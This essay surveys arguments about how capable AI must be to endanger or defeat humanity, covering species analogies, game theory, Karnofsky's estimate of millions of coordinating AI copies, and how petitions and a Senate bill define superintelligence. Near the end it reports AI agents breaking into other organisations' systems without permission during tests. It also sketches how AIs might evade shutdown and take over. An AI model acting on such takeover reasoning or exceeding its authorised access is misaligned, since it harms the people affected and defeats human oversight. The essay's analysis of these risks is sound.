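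Several commenters reply that intelligence might matter little until it passes some threshold. One suggests that the threshold is the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, and that a bow and arrow would be enough. Below it, a large brain mostly just uses a lot of energy, and animals with claws win fights. If so, we can learn little about AI from leopards and gnats, because humans are the only species past the threshold. But as another commenter concedes, this leaves only one case to reason from.

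The post's writer similarly thinks that humans win because they differ qualitatively from all other animals, and that a similar divide might separate AI from us. The writer calls this an open question and has seen no reason to be 90% confident that the divide exists.

Without a second divide, AI and humans would be on the same side of the first, and relations between human societies might be a better guide than relations between species. Grace and Young note that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is evidence against assuming extinction, but it is less reassuring about control, because colonial rule often lasted for generations. Colonial powers also usually needed the people they ruled as workers and taxpayers. An AI that could run mines and factories with robots wouldn't have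 that reason for restraint.

A commenter on the post adds that people who worry about AI often think of chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Many animal conflicts are different, and a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price explained such restraint with a model now called the Hawk-Dove game. Write V for the value of the prize, C for the cost of losing a fight and p for the chance of winning. An animal that fights an opponent who fights back can expect:

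- p × V − (1 − p) × C

An animal that yields neither gains nor loses anything, so it should fight only if its chance of winning, p, is greater than C/(V + C), where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from losing a fight. If V is 10 and C is 40, two evenly matched animals would each lose 15 on average by fighting, and neither should fight unless its chance of winning is above 80%.

A stronger side can have good reason to leave a weaker one alone if it could lose a lot in a fight. But the same fight can be worth starting if the stronger side is likely enough to win, so the size of the gap matters. A small lead over humans might leave an AI with a lot to lose from conflict. A lead like ours over gorillas would leave it with very little, just as people who clear a forest don't worry that the gorillas there will defeat them.

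The commenter also points out that a less intelligent player can win by making a commitment. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver who has visibly committed to going straight forces a rational opponent to swerve. Humans might commit in advance to shutting down data centres. This would deter an AI only if it still depended on those data centres and believed the threat.

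*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more broadly that agents with conflicting goals, including different species, have often coexisted without catastrophe, so an AI with goals unlike ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Being ignored is not very reassuring, because people mostly ignored the animals whose forests they cleared, and the essay itself accepts that an AI could cause a catastrophe incidentally.

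### Where human power came from

A commenter in the same thread quotes an objection from *Better without AI* by the writer David Chapman. Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until cumulative culture gave them better technology. He adds that nobody really knows what part intelligence plays in science and technology.

Chapman is right that humans became powerful late, but the delay doesn't rule out intelligence as a cause. Chimpanzees had the same hundreds of thousands of years and accumulated very little. Human intelligence may have been necessary but not sufficient for our later power.

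If intelligence brings power only after a long period of accumulation, an AI would be dangerous soon only if it could skip that period. Language models largely skip it by training on what people have already written. Another commenter doubts that someone in 1950 with the code and computers for a modern language model could have got it to do much, since there was no internet to train it on. Today's developers have the internet, so Chapman's history gives little reason to expect AI to take as long as humans did.

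Grace asks what individual intelligence is worth without a society. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantages come from other people's discoveries and from institutions that help millions of strangers work together. She writes that even within one society, geniuses live much like everyone else, and cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

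The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not be able to invent better weapons than such a project, and that people who expect it to are wrong by a factor of about 100,000. They expect an AI that is smarter than one person to achieve what takes a whole society.

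Yudkowsky answers a similar argument by saying that humans differ too little from each other to show what a larger difference would do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without studying human games. No person could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the best professionals, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days, outperforming the knowledge of the game that a whole culture had accumulated.

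Go is unusually favourable to this kind of learning, because a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it. Someone designing a weapon or a drug has to build and test it. Yudkowsky allows for such delays. He guesses that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might make research only 50 times as fast, because the experiments would still need computing time, though that would still be an enormous speed-up.

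Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AI will extract information from humanity's records and coordinate with other AIs more easily than people do, which would put it in an even stronger position than the comparison with one person suggests. She is less sure that it would have everything else that makes a person powerful. People learn some things only by living and working with others. They can also own property, hold office and sign contracts, and humans may choose not to let AI do these things. If an AI's owners keep the money it earns, it gains no resources of its own from its work.

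This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence automatically brings power, but it relies on people withholding access even when granting it is profitable. A company that lets an AI run its accounts and order its supplies has already given it some of the powers of an employee, whoever legally owns the money.

Grace's other doubt is that people with AI tools are a moving baseline. If their tools are always nearly as good as the most capable independent AI, that AI's lead over them stays small, and they would lose control more slowly, if at all.

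Grace thinks an independent AI would keep some advantages, such as using its abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. This helps with quick, minor tasks, but hardly matters for a decision as large as buying a house, when anyone can take the time to find the calculator. The smoother use of abilities could matter in a military crisis, though, and Grace accepts that independent AIs could have a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change rapidly.

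Counting AI tools as part of the human side also assumes that the tools will stay on that side. If the AI that people rely on for defence has the same goals as the AI they are defending against, giving people more AI doesn't improve their position.

### Danger from numbers

The risk may not require a species-sized gap. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He asks only whether AIs could do this if they worked together, not whether they would want to.

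Training a large AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. Karnofsky bases his estimates on a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations a second to run:

- copies running for a year = training calculations / (calculations per second × seconds in a year)
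- 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million

By Karnofsky's comparison, this many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves. They would also equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people. The developer could then spend what the copies earned on more computers, and have the copies research ways to run more of themselves on each computer.

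Karnofsky's estimate is rough. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and substituting her figure alone would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He says using all her central estimates would strengthen his case, since AI would arrive later and take more computing to train. In the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a future AI that could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed on the computing clusters expected by about 2027. One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million at human speed, and five million at 100 times would do as much as 500 million. Karnofsky's figure lies within that range.

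AI copies equal in number to 6% of the world's workforce could have a better chance of defeating the rest than their share suggests, because large groups often coordinate badly. If a group's output grew only with the square root of its size, 6% as many workers would produce about a quarter as much. Humans would also have to stop most of their normal work to bring everyone into the contest. The copies might coordinate better than people because they would all start with the same knowledge, but they might also share the same blind spots.

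*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response whose writer claims no specialist knowledge, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that it depends on such large numbers. That doubt seems right, because nobody knows how many human-level AIs a takeover would require. A few thousand able hackers could do more damage than millions of accountants. Even hundreds of millions of copies could do little if people kept control of the computers they ran on.

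The comparison with an army is also misleading in one respect, because the copies lack soldiers' bodies. Karnofsky replies that we would be worried if an enormous, highly skilled population on another planet were trying to destroy civilisation over the internet. AIs could gain physical power through machines they already operate and people who help them. He grants that the AIs would have a harder time if people could switch off the servers, but he expects some of them to find computers that people can't easily shut down.

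He also doubts that competing companies and governments would keep each other's AIs in check, because that depends on the AIs staying loyal to their different owners rather than cooperating with each other. He doesn't expect early warnings to be enough either, because revolutions also have warning signs and can still begin suddenly once people think they can win.

These replies depend heavily on Karnofsky's starting assumption that the AIs coordinate against us. If most of them didn't, the loyal ones would add to the human side, and an AI rebellion could be badly outnumbered. His argument therefore supports the claim that human-level AI could be dangerous more strongly than it supports any claim about how likely a takeover is.

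### Thresholds based on what an AI could do

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger begins before superintelligence. On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. The takeover scenario in their book begins with AIs only slightly smarter than people. They expect superintelligence, perhaps soon, but their warning doesn't depend on AI being as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

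If AI can become dangerous before it is superintelligent, superintelligence may be the wrong threshold. Rob Bensinger, criticizing Bostrom's definitions on a forum, suggested two replacements. The first is whether an AI can match the technical abilities of an average human engineer in at least one complicated, real-world scientific field. The second is whether it is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competing AGI. He thought superintelligence was too high a threshold for the start of the important period and too low for its end, when one AI or its owner has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

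| Threshold | Compared with | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla problem | Humans in general | Exceed them as they exceed other apes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The smartest individuals | Be at least slightly better overall |
| Karnofsky | One skilled remote worker | Match that worker, in enough copies |
| Bensinger, start | An average engineer in one field | Match that engineer |
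| Bensinger, end | Rival AI projects | Stop them from deploying an AGI |

Bensinger's second threshold doesn't use a human baseline. If AI research output doubles every four months, a developer with a year's lead over its closest rival has eight times the rival's output, while one with a month's lead has only about 1.2 times as much. The same AI could therefore be decisive with the longer lead but not with the shorter one. His first threshold is easier to test, but people could reasonably disagree about whether AI had met it by 2026. The best models did well on long programming tasks that were easy to check, but much less well on messier work.

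A METR investigation described how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests.

None of these models far exceeded humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to act outside the limits people set for it. But breaking into a company requires much less capability than defeating everyone who might respond. OpenAI could still pause some of its training afterwards, which an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could have prevented. The incidents are therefore evidence of how little capability an AI needs to do unauthorised harm, but they provide little evidence of how much it would need before people could no longer stop it.

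Vinding worries that the chimpanzee comparison makes people focus on a single AI that suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone, and neglect institutions and wider cultural changes. He adds that this doesn't justify complacency. One reason may be Karnofsky's argument that a large population of ordinary AIs working throughout the economy could be dangerous even if none of them makes a sudden leap.

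### What public texts count as superintelligence

The baseline has practical consequences once people write it into petitions and laws. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

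"All humans" could mean every individual, which puts the threshold close to I. J. Good's, or everyone working together, which makes it civilisation-level superintelligence. "Significantly" requires a margin but doesn't specify its size.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, sets the threshold much lower. Its definition of "artificial superintelligence" has three conditions. First, the AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals. Second, it must be able to match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Third, it must potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI that only matches humans can meet the second condition, which therefore resembles many definitions of AGI. The third is closer to Bensinger's approach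 because it concerns whether the AI could escape human control.

| Imaginary system | Statement, if "all humans" means each person | Statement, if it means everyone together | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at hacking, poor at most other tasks | No | No | No |
| Matches a typical professional at most tasks | No | No | Yes, if it meets the other two conditions |
| 300 million copies of that AI | Only if the copies count as one system | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |
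| Narrowly beats the best expert in every field | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Far outperforms the best expert in every field | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, on the same condition |
| Far outperforms humanity combined | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

Karnofsky's 300 million workers might therefore fall outside the Statement's definition, even though he thinks they could defeat humanity. The Senate bill would probably include them if they could also modify themselves. Neither definition covers an AI that is dangerous in only one field, however much damage it could do.

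A ban on developing superintelligence would still affect some weaker systems, because regulators would have to stop a project before it succeeded. To do that, they need something they can measure before training, and test scores are available only afterwards. The Senate bill's testing programme applies to AI trained with more than 10^26 calculations, whatever the AI can do. Karnofsky's imagined training run would use 10,000 times as many. Computing is easier to measure than intelligence, but the threshold could miss a dangerous AI trained with less computing and include a harmless one trained with more.

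The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has "Super Intelligence" in its title. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can appoint an auditor without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent, so commitments like these can begin before anyone agrees on a baseline. But they apply to a model only if its developer has signed, even if the model far exceeds every human.
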